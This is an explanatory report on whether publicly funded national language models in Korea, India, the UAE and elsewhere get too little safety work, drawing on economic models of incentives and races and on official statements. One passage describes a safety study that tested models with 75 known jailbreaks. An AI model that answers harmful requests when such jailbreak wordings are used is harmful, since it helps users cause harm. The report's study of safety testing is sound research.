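# Do State-Funded National AI Models Underinvest in Safety?

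## State-funded models, safety work and the meaning of underinvestment

A national model is a language model that a domestic institution builds with public money, public computing power or public ownership, and that its backers present as a national alternative to foreign models. Language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and write more text. Since the early 2020s, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India, Japan and Switzerland have each supported at least one national model, mostly to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and to serve local languages better.

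Safety work is what a developer does to keep a model from causing harm. It includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, measuring how often it fails, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave so the developer can fix the faults before release. Whether national models get too little of this work depends on which models count, what the work costs, and what "too little" means.

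### What counts as a national model

Policy documents usually use the term "sovereign AI", which has no settled meaning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites two definitions. The World Economic Forum's is about reducing reliance on foreign technology, while under IBM's, any organisation can have AI sovereignty if it controls its own systems. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that the American chipmaker NVIDIA even applies the label "sovereign-ai" to multilingual models that it fine-tuned itself.

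Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no accepted definition of a sovereign LLM in academic papers, policy reports and interviews, so they wrote their own in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. It has three parts. Domestic companies or institutions develop the model, typically in close alignment with a national AI agenda or with public funding. Its training data come from local sources or are chosen to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Its makers present it, openly or implicitly, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

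Public money appears only in the first part, as one of two typical signs, so Mistral and Qwen can qualify on grounds unrelated to funding. Mistral AI is a French company with mostly private investors. Chae and colleagues include it because it describes its mission in terms of European autonomy, tests its models in French, German and Spanish, and takes its name from a wind of southern France. They include Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its developers stress its results on Chinese-language tests.

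This breadth is a problem for a question about public funding. Chae and colleagues found several of the models they tested easy to trick into harmful answers, but their sample mixes state-funded and private developers, so it cannot show that state funding was the cause. The narrower definition at the start of this section therefore requires public support. It also drops the condition on training data, because the first Falcon models from Abu Dhabi were a state project even though they were trained mostly on English web pages.

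Some models are hard to classify as national or not. Researchers from many countries trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and wanted an open model for everyone, so it is "national" mainly in who paid for the machine. Mistral's models are not national, although in November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to supply AI to public administration. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes this arrangement as a hybrid of buying and building. A Mistral model would become national if a state began to pay for its training, but buying the finished product is not enough.

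### How states pay

Support takes five forms, and most cases combine several of them.

Cash is the most flexible form of support, because a developer can spend it on salaries as easily as on machines. India's IT ministry awarded ₹988.6 crore (about 9.9 billion rupees) to BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, according to a press release in The Tribune.

Free or cheap computing power is more common. Training runs on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which small developers can rarely afford. The Korean government lends them to teams in its national programme. In August 2026 a ministry official valued the next six months' loan at about 40 billion won per team, based on GPU rental prices (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, iNews24). India subsidises GPU time, but published figures for the state's share differ. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI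 Stack* (2026), a government paper, gives up to 25 per cent of computing costs, and The Free Press Journal gives up to 40 per cent. An unnamed insider quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts it at 100 per cent for developers of large general-purpose models. The figures may describe different parts of the scheme.

States also provide data. Korea planned to buy about 10 billion won worth of datasets for its teams, including holdings of the National Archives and the patent office, and to add broadcast video worth another 20 billion won (The Korea Times, 2025, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*). This material can teach a model about Korea, but no archive contains examples of dangerous requests paired with good refusals.

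"State-funded" is a matter of degree, since a government may own all of a model's developer or only a token share. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. The Free Press Journal reported that India expected to hold 1 to 2 per cent of the start-up Sarvam in return for subsidised GPUs, while private investors put $234 million into the first part of the same funding round. At a company like Sarvam, any neglect of safety could just as well come from the private investors' wishes as from the state's.

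The last form is a guaranteed customer. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), Indian officials said in November 2026 that the government was likely to push departments to use domestic models and might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The sectors they named included defence.

| Country | Model or programme | Developer | Main public support | Date |
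|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | BLOOM | BigScience, an international research workshop | Time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay | Release in July 2022 |
| UAE | Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | State ownership of the developer | First models in 2023 |
| France | Lucie | Linagora and the OpenLLM-France community | Time on Jean Zay; support from the France 2030 investment plan | Release in January 2025 |
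| South Korea | National AI foundation model project | Five consortia at first; LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain | GPUs, data, labour costs, an official "K-AI" label | Since August 2025 |
| India | Sarvam | Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up | Subsidised GPUs, partly in exchange for shares | Selection in 2025 |
| India | BharatGen | University consortium | Government grant | Award in 2025 |
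| Japan | LLM-jp | National Institute of Informatics (NII) | Public research institute | LLM-jp-4 in April 2026 |
| Japan | GENIAC | Many companies and institutes | Help with compute and datasets | Since February 2024 |
| Switzerland | Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre | Publicly funded Alps supercomputer | Release in September 2025 |

GENIAC is a funding programme, not a model. Japan's economy ministry, METI, runs it in cycles of about six months, and the fourth cycle supports 16 projects. Korea's programme is a knockout competition. The Korean ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and will start a separate, much larger programme for frontier models a month later, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

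### How developers make a model, and where safety work comes in

A developer first decides whether to train a model from scratch or adapt one that someone else has published. The Korean ministry praised its five teams for building from scratch, and NII also builds its models this way. AI Singapore, which makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, began from scratch but switched to adapting open models because full training had become impractical for a government team. The choice affects safety because a team that starts from scratch must do all the safety training itself, while a team that adapts a finished assistant such as Meta's Llama 3 inherits some. However, further training on local text may accidentally weaken the adapted model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

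Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of text. Safety work at this stage means deciding what to leave out of the training data, such as private data, abusive material and perhaps detailed instructions for making weapons, and then filtering the whole corpus. The Apertus corpus contained about 15 trillion tokens, and training on it used about 6 million GPU hours. Lu and colleagues, some of whom led the work on Apertus and SEA-LION, recall that even agreeing on the data policies took a long time.

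Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant, and most safety training happens at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. These include dangerous requests that are refused and harmless requests that sound dangerous but are answered. Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens in pre-training and 8 billion in supervised fine-tuning, less than a thousandth as many. The main expense is writing the examples, especially in languages that have none yet.

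Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a person or another model scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The Chinese company MiniMax reported using about 258,000 GPU hours, or $0.53 million, for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. Most of that went to improving reasoning, so a developer would need less for safety alone. By comparison, Sarvam received 4,096 state-provided GPUs for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. Running day and night, they would supply about 18 million GPU hours, roughly seventy times what MiniMax used. The chips differ a little and the estimate is rough, but a developer with that much compute seems unlikely to lack the machine time for safety training.

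Safety evaluation before release measures how often the model gives harmful, false or otherwise unacceptable answers and whether it has dangerous abilities. A basic version costs very little. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with each of 75 known jailbreaks (wordings that tend to get round a model's refusals), collecting 750 answers per model, which takes less than a day on one GPU. Good tests in a small language cost far more. The SEA-LION team found no high-quality test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to make its own. Lu and colleagues warn that local test questions need extensive human expertise, and that using another language model as the judge raises a chicken-and-egg problem, presumably because someone must first check how well the judge understands the language. Red teaming also needs people who know the local language and can imagine what an attacker would try. In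 some fields, such as biology or computer security, they need expert knowledge too.

After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still log misuse, add filters and correct mistakes. It can do little of this with open weights, because anyone can download the trained parameters and train the refusals out of their own copy. The Korean teams proposed generous open-source terms, and India intends to make its subsidised models public, so more depends on safety work before release. Each new version also needs new tests. Chae and colleagues doubt that safety measures described for one version always carry over to the next.

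Most spending on safety work therefore goes to people and the data they write, while the most common form of state support is GPU time, which developers cannot use to pay annotators. Korea is a partial exception. Its programme also covers labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*, so its teams could in principle use it to pay safety staff.

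### Three meanings of "underinvest"

Underinvestment can mean that a national developer spends less on safety than comparable private developers do. The result depends heavily on which developers count as comparable. Suppose a public laboratory spends €500,000 of a €10 million budget on safety, and a large company spends €20 million of €1 billion. The laboratory spends a larger share of its budget, 5 per cent against 2 per cent, but the company spends forty times as much. The absolute amount often matters more than the share, because a good set of test questions in Korean costs about the same whatever the size of the model. A fair comparison needs a private developer of similar size and should give both the share and the amount.

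Underinvestment can also mean that the developer spends less than the model's risks call for. If *s* is spending on safety and *H(s)* is the expected harm to society in euros at that level of spending, then *s* is too low as long as one more euro would prevent more than a euro of expected harm (−*H′(s)* > 1). Expected harm depends on what the model can do and on who relies on it. A weak model that only researchers download may need little safety work, but the same model needs more if a benefits office or a defence ministry uses it. A government that guarantees the model customers therefore raises the required spending even if the model itself doesn't change. A state-funded developer that matches private developers' spending may still underinvest in this sense, because they may be spending too little themselves.

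Third, underinvestment could mean that the developer or the funder spends less than the funder promised. One of the IndiaAI Mission's seven components, for instance, is called "Safe & Trusted AI". This is the easiest of the three tests to apply, because outsiders can check such a promise against budgets and grant rules. It is also the easiest to pass, because a government that made no promise passes by default.

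A model can fail one test and pass another. A small university model with no red team falls short of private practice, but it may carry so little risk that the money was better spent elsewhere. A capable model whose developer kept every promise may still be badly under-tested because the promises were modest. Only a shortfall against risk would give a government good reason to change its grants, but it is also the hardest to establish because nobody has a reliable estimate of *H(s)*.

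### Why the spending is hard to see

Developers almost never publish what they spend on safety, and many publish no spending figures at all. Lu and colleagues collected training details for 25 models and found a dollar figure for only four, none of which were among the six Falcon, Apertus and SEA-LION models on their list. Published costs also tend to cover only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group they cite, estimates that the whole development process uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute. Lu and colleagues describe making alignment datasets as slow and labour-intensive, but do not say how much it costs.

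Secrecy probably explains part of this, especially where a company mixes public support with investors' money. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending. The same engineers and the same fine-tuning run make a model both more helpful and safer, so any division of the cost is somewhat arbitrary. Borrowed GPUs have no invoice, so the Korean official had to value them at rental prices. And a developer whose funder never asks for a safety figure has little reason to calculate one.

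Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. They can check whether a funder's budget has lines labelled as safety, and how many points a ministry gives safety when it scores its teams. They can also read a model's technical report and note what safety work it describes. Chae and colleagues did so and found no safety measures described for the Thai model Typhoon or AI Sweden's Nordic model. These reports can understate or overstate a team's safety work, since a team may test carefully but write little, or write at length about a brief test.

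The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model. Outsiders can compute it without the developer's help, at least for open models. But it doesn't measure the developer's effort. A team that adapts Llama 3 can score well because of safety training that Meta paid for, and a team that worked hard on safety can score badly if testers choose an attack it had not prepared for. Chae and colleagues used a single family of attacks and say that other methods might change the comparison. A high rate is good evidence that a model needed more safety work than it got, but much weaker evidence of how much money was spent on that work or whether the funder's rules were to blame.

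## Why public funding could crowd out safety work

Economic theories about rewarding measured results and about races both suggest that public funding could crowd out safety work. But there is also a serious argument that public developers should do more safety work than private ones.

### Rewards for what the funder can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when someone does several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Critics of such schemes preferred a fixed salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when that is the better choice.

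For a national model, the ministry is the employer and the development team does the work. Let *t₁* be the team's effort on capability and *t₂* its effort on safety. This effort gives the ministry a benefit *B(t₁, t₂)* and costs the team *C(t₁, t₂)*. The benefit rises with effort at a decreasing rate, and the cost rises at an increasing rate. The ministry cannot see effort, only a noisy sign of capability, such as a benchmark score *x = t₁ + ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ²*. It pays the team *αx + β*, where *α* is the reward per point and *β* is a fixed sum. The parameter *r* measures how much the team dislikes uncertain income.

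The team works on each task until the reward for a little more effort equals the cost. Knowing this, the ministry chooses the *α* that gives the largest joint surplus, *B − C − ½rα²σ²*, where the last term is the cost of exposing the team to luck. If the ministry cannot measure safety at all, but the team does some safety work anyway, the best reward for capability is

*α* = (*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / (1 + *rσ²*(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂²*/*C₂₂*))

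*B₁* and *B₂* are the benefits of a little more work on capability and on safety, respectively. *C₁₂* measures how effort on capability changes the cost of extra effort on safety. If the two tasks compete for the same engineers, *C₁₂* is positive, and the best reward for capability falls as *B₂* rises. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative, and rewarding capability also increases safety work.

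The result is stronger if both tasks draw on a single pool of attention and a model with no safety work is worthless to the ministry, so that *B(t₁, 0) = 0*. Any positive reward for capability then leads the team to drop safety completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind how they divide it. A fixed payment is therefore best, even if the team is indifferent to risk, because the team will divide its work as the ministry wishes. The assumption that a model is worthless without safety work is too strong for most national models, since researchers can use a model that has had no safety training, but a weaker form of the same pressure remains.

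An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. A team has 100 weeks of staff time and spends *c* weeks on capability and *s* on safety. Its funder uses a weighted score, in which strength elsewhere can offset weak safety. The team maximises its score, *a√c + b√s*, where *a* and *b* are the funder's weights and the square roots mean that each extra week adds less than the one before. At the best split, moving a little time from one task to the other gains nothing, so *a/(2√c) = b/(2√s)*, which gives *s/c = (b/a)²*.

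| Weights, capability to safety | Safety's share of the weights | Weeks on safety | Safety level (*√s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 7 to 3 | 30% | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 | 7.1 |

When safety has a tenth of the weight, the team spends little more than a hundredth of its time on it. The exact figure depends on using square roots to model returns. If returns fell off faster, as they do with logarithms, the team would spend 10 weeks on safety at the same 9-to-1 weighting. If they didn't fall off at all, it would spend none.

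If the funder also sets a pass/fail condition, requiring a safety level of at least 4 whatever the team's other scores, the team needs at least 16 weeks of safety work. At weights of 9 to 1, it spends exactly 16 weeks instead of 1.2, and its capability level (*√c*) falls from 9.9 to 9.2, or by about 8 per cent. At 4 to 1, it also spends exactly 16. A modest minimum can thus produce as much safety work as giving safety about 30 per cent of the weight. Above that share, the weights matter again because the team would choose more than 16 weeks anyway. But the minimum gives the team no reason to exceed it, and it works only if the funder can measure safety. If the test is a fixed list of known questions, the team can train on the list, and the funder has the same problem as the school.

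Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. A funder could do this with a set-aside, a share of the grant that the team may spend only on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, but they concede that an employer cannot always separate tasks. A team would have this difficulty if it used one fine-tuning run to make its model both helpful and safe.

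A private investor who looks only at benchmark scores creates the same pressure to neglect safety. Public funding does worse only if the state measures less of what matters than investors and customers do. That could happen because a company with paying customers may lose contracts after an embarrassing failure, while a grant-funded team may keep its support as long as it delivers the required results on time. But a public institute with a steady budget is more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker on a fixed wage and should face less of this pressure. The theory is therefore more worrying for Korea's knockout competition, which ranks teams by a weighted score, than for an institute such as Japan's NII.

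Public support in the form of GPU time takes no money away from safety work, but it can take staff away, because someone has to run the larger training jobs.

### Races between developers

In a race, a team may neglect safety even if its funder cares about it, because caution takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

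If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the change adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when *se/μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ/(en)*, up to the maximum of 1. More teams, more enmity and a larger advantage from lowering safety (a smaller *μ*) all reduce safety.

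Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these disaster probabilities for *e = 1* and *μ = 2*:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety to stay ahead. Its safety level is *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead, until the lead is large enough for full safety. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, with *e = 0.5* and *μ = 5*, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because a weak team is less likely to win against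 more rivals.

The finding that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous has not held up well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studied a race between two states and let luck play a part instead of assuming that the best performer always wins. States competed less when they learned they were far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learned they were close. On balance, the race was safer when capabilities were public than when they were private, unless a small lead was nearly enough to decide it.

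Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The race disappears if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Many national developers release open weights, but this doesn't meet the condition while the leading laboratories keep their methods secret.

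A new national AI model adds to the danger these models describe only if its developer could win, although read literally they imply that every new one does. National developers mostly trail the leading American and Chinese laboratories by a wide margin, and in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case a team that far behind gains nothing by cutting safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces economists' work on this effect, the "discouragement of laggards" in research races, back to the 1980s. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of races between states, a weak laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, but a highly adversarial one that is closer to the leader will take the risk. The developer of a small European research model is much more like the weak laggard.

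These race models also cover only catastrophic risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country, the follower adds no such risk until it reaches the first frontier milestone. That result doesn't apply to bad medical advice or help with fraud, which a weaker AI model can give today. A team could therefore count as harmless in the race models and still do too little to protect its users.

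People may also race when it makes little sense. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. There is weaker evidence for the effect of being behind, which was significant in one full specification (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). A player a few steps behind one opponent is also in a very different position from a ministry years behind several companies. The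 experiment does little more than make it plausible that fear of falling behind causes racing.

The race model best fits competition between national developers within the same country. Korea's three remaining teams are competing for two places, and they can compare their models on public benchmarks. The race model may understate their incentive to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, a disaster wipes out the winner's prize, so each team has a strong reason to be careful. If a Korean model gives harmful answers, users bear most of the harm, and the team loses its place only if the ministry tests for such answers and counts them against the team.

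### Why a public developer might do more

Companies may skimp on safety too, and some economists expect the state to do better at work that is hard to specify in a contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares public services run by government employees with the same services run by private contractors, using prisons as its main case. A manager can put effort *x* into cutting costs, which saves *k(x)* but does damage *d(x)* to quality that no contract can rule out in advance. Effort is efficient up to the point where *k′(x) − d′(x) = 1*. The contractor keeps the saving and ignores the damage, so it increases its effort until *k′(x) = 1* and cuts too much.

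The public manager needs the government's consent and has to share the net gain, so cost-cutting stops where *(λ/2)(k′(x) − d′(x)) = 1*. Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that would be lost without the manager. The manager therefore cuts costs too little. For the same reasons, the manager has a weaker incentive than the contractor to find improvements, unless the manager is irreplaceable (*λ = 1*), when the two incentives are equal. Public provision is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or public managers have strong enough incentives to make them.

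A contract may not forbid a developer from cutting costs by skipping red-team exercises, so on this argument a public laboratory would skip fewer of them than a private contractor. But a public laboratory may be slower to make improvements, such as inventing new tests for Korean or Khmer. The argument also depends on who owns and controls the developer, not on who funds it, so it could favour the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or the universities behind Apertus. Sarvam and SK Telecom are closer to the contractor because they are private companies that receive public support.

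Hart and colleagues assume in their main model that officials serve the public, but they note that patronage can lead governments to keep too much in public hands. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* offers another explanation for public managers' weak incentives, which is that governments enforce their budgets less strictly. This could help or harm safety, because a team that expects more money when it overspends has less reason to skip tests but also less reason to finish them.

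Advocates of "public AI" base much of their case on reduced pressure to earn revenue. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir argue that public investment would make governments independent of companies with conflicting interests and allow democratic oversight. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* suggests that a public model could set a baseline of ethical development that companies would have to match. These are arguments about what public AI could be, not evidence that existing national models work this way. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) also favour public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation*, but warn that it must be competitive with private products "or risk irrelevance". A public developer that heeds this warning has some of the same reasons to hurry as a private one.

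It is uncertain whether voters would insist on safety. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for natural disaster relief but not for preparation. Yet the paper estimated that a dollar of preparation was worth about 15 dollars in avoided damage. Safety work is also preparation, and its successes are just as invisible. But Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports newer research by Short and co-authors, which found that Americans do support prevention and vote for candidates and referendums accordingly. Still, voters who support flood defences won't necessarily ask a minister about a chatbot's refusal rates. Voter pressure is hardly relevant in Abu Dhabi, where voters do not choose the government.

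The argument that safety is a public good is stronger than the one about voters. With *H(s)* again as the expected harm, a developer that bears only a fraction *θ* of it will stop spending on safety when *−θH′(s) = 1*. A government that counts all the harm to its residents should keep spending until *−H′(s) = 1*. It also has reason to pay for test questions and training examples that any developer can use, since a company that produced them would be helping its competitors for free.

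This is consistent with the multitask model, because a ministry can care a lot about safety and still write grant rules that reward only capability. The team then has little reason to work on safety unless it shares the ministry's concern. In the illustrative example, a team that cared enough to treat the safety weight as 3 instead of 1 would spend 10 weeks on safety instead of 1.2. The amount of safety work therefore depends largely on the ministry's grant rules and on whom it hires.

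### What documents and tests could check

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for measured results | Safety work grows when the funder gives it more weight or sets a minimum. Models do better on the funder's own safety tests than on similar tests it does not use. | Grant rules, technical reports, independent tests |
| Competition at home | Teams cut safety work when close rivals face the same deadline, and restore it once the contest ends. | Successive versions of competing models |
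| Race with the world leaders | Developers near the frontier cut corners; those far behind do not. | Official statements, release dates, independent tests |
| Public ownership | State-owned laboratories skip less safety work than private companies of similar size, including companies with public grants. | Budgets, technical reports |
| Safety as a public good | Funders pay for safety data and tests, and teams publish them for others to use. | Budget lines, published datasets |
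| Small budgets or inexperience | Private developers of similar size and age do just as little. | Comparison with private developers |

The last row matters because public funding could be blamed for a safety shortfall in national models even if all small developers had the same shortfall. More than one explanation can also be true. A Korean team that skips red teaming before a deadline could be responding to the scoring weights, its rivals, a shortage of staff, or some combination of these. Comparing the three Korean teams with each other can't isolate the effect of the weights, since all three face the same ones. That would require a rule change between rounds or a similar team with a different funder.

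## Catch-up goals and national prestige in official statements

If a ministry mainly wants to catch up with foreign rivals, its grant rules will probably reward catching up. Official statements are therefore a useful first check on the theories about rewards and races, although governments don't always spend in line with what their ministers say. South Korea offers the most material, because its ministers have had to explain and defend their programme repeatedly since 2025.

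### Why governments want their own models

CSET groups governments' motives for funding national AI models under three headings. National interest covers security and economic growth. Technological sovereignty means control over sensitive data and infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology. Soft power is influence abroad through values and culture. Among CSET's case studies, France is motivated mainly by technological sovereignty and Singapore by soft power, while India has all three motives. President Macron made a typical French argument in November 2025, when he asked for a European preference in public procurement and complained that Europe in practice prefers foreign suppliers.

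Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed national strategies and found six motives. The last column of the table is an inference from these motives, not part of Chatham House's analysis.

| Motive | Example | Safety work it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Fear that US authorities could demand data from American cloud companies | Protection of data and systems |
| Economic growth | Japan's shrinking workforce | Reliability in business use |
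| Public services | India's plans for health care and farming | Accurate advice in local languages |
| Geopolitical leverage | The UAE's deal to host a large OpenAI data centre | Little that is specific to a model |
| National values | SEA-LION and Apertus | Tests for bias and cultural mistakes |
| Dominating the frontier | The United States and China only | Tests for dangerous abilities |

Neither list includes safety as a motive. This is limited evidence of neglect, because both lists explain why a state wants its own AI, and a government can care about safety without building a model for that reason. The values heading comes closest to safety, since the European Union's 2025 action plan promotes trustworthy AI. But Chatham House notes that non-democratic governments also want models that match their values, partly to control content that might threaten the regime. A chatbot that avoids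 politics could satisfy such a government and still give dangerous medical advice.

CSET also says that policy discussions of sovereign AI often neglect governance and security, along with talent, capital and research. So safety may be one of several things governments overlook when they focus on chips and models.

### Korea's moving target

Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) and science ministry published the country's official AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, in February 2026. The twenty-seventh of its 99 tasks is to obtain a general-purpose model. The plan argues that Korea needs a model based on its own technology because relying on the models of particular countries or companies creates risks for security, the economy and control over data. The model would serve as national infrastructure in administration, education, medicine and care.

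The task's only recommendation is that the science ministry obtain internationally competitive models in stages by the end of 2027 and support their use as the basic model for government AI projects. The recommendation includes no safety condition, even though medicine and care are among the intended uses. The ministry gave similar reasons when it announced the first-round results in January 2026. According to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026), it wanted to reduce technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on global models.

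Ministers usually express the goal as a rank or a ratio. In its 2026 work plan, the ministry aimed to have one of the world's ten best models by the second half of the year and made becoming a top-three AI power its highest priority, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. The minister explains in Bizhankook's *Minister of Science and ICT Bae Kyung-hoon* that "top three" means a level comparable to that of the United States and China.

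Officials had aims besides rank. President Lee Jae-myung asked at a briefing whether the goal was AI that benefits everyone or sovereign AI itself. Bae answered that the ministry wanted a sovereign model as the basis for services that citizens would notice.

The project aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. This kind of target rises whenever the leaders improve, so a team may never reach a point where it can safely move staff to other work. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that, by August 2026, the best model in the Korean programme scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, about 75 per cent of the leading score of 63, held by the best Claude model. The ministry said it would continue the competition but was considering concentrating support on a single developer instead of dividing GPUs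 among several.

The minister then defended both projects. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Bae wrote on Facebook that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today". Bae added that the older project should continue because industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. In response to the ministry's explanation that the AI landscape had changed, the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon said that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that Korea lacked a strategy.

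In October the ministry presented a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, more than 20 times the roughly 200 billion won that The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* had reported for the original project. Bae wanted the new project's models to match those of the United States and China, according to The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*. However, 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* that vice minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete as equals with rich American companies and hoped to come close to China's best open models.

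In the race models, a developer this far behind gains little by cutting corners and may give up. The Korean government instead responded to the gap with far more money. This suggests that the wish to catch up affects spending, but not that it reduces safety work, since a better-funded project can afford more of it.

The provisional budget gives more cause for concern. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs and 800 billion won for training data, which together use up the whole budget. Private companies must match the public investment, so their share could pay for safety staff, and some of the data money could buy examples for safety training. But the budget breakdown doesn't require either.

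### Emblems, launches and summits

Appeals to national prestige are easier to find at ceremonies than in strategy documents. At the project's launch in September 2025, the ministry gave its five teams a "K-AI" emblem to use as they wished. The minister spoke of a "sense of mission", and the head of LG AI Research promised results "that will make our citizens proud", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five National AI Teams Receive 'K-AI' Emblem at Project Launch Ceremony*.

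The teams showed their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025 to more than 1,000 industry leaders and researchers. Bae told the audience that many countries, including the United States and China, were watching. The Korea Times described the models' size, efficiency, benchmark results and intended uses. LG's model, for instance, reached 104 per cent of the performance of two open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba, an easier comparison than the leading models the project targets. The newspaper mentioned no safety results, though its short report could have left out safety tests that the teams presented.

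A national title makes losing more damaging. Ryu admitted in October 2026 that the competition had "created a stigma" for the eliminated companies. For a large company such as SK Telecom, keeping the title may matter as much as keeping the borrowed GPUs. That gives companies more reason to concentrate on whatever the judges measure.

Prestige could also encourage safety work. A government that puts its name on a model shares the embarrassment when the model fails, so it has a reason to demand tests. That reason is strongest for failures that journalists can easily find, such as an offensive answer about national history, and much weaker for slow or hidden harms. Concern for prestige also gives officials little reason to publish bad results.

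India displayed its national ambition mainly through a diplomatic event, the India AI Impact Summit, which the government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. CSET describes it as the first large global AI event in the Global South to discuss regulation, safety and inclusive development. CSET presents the summit, Sarvam and BharatGen as parts of an effort that serves independence and influence abroad. It also counts safety frameworks among the IndiaAI Mission's investments.

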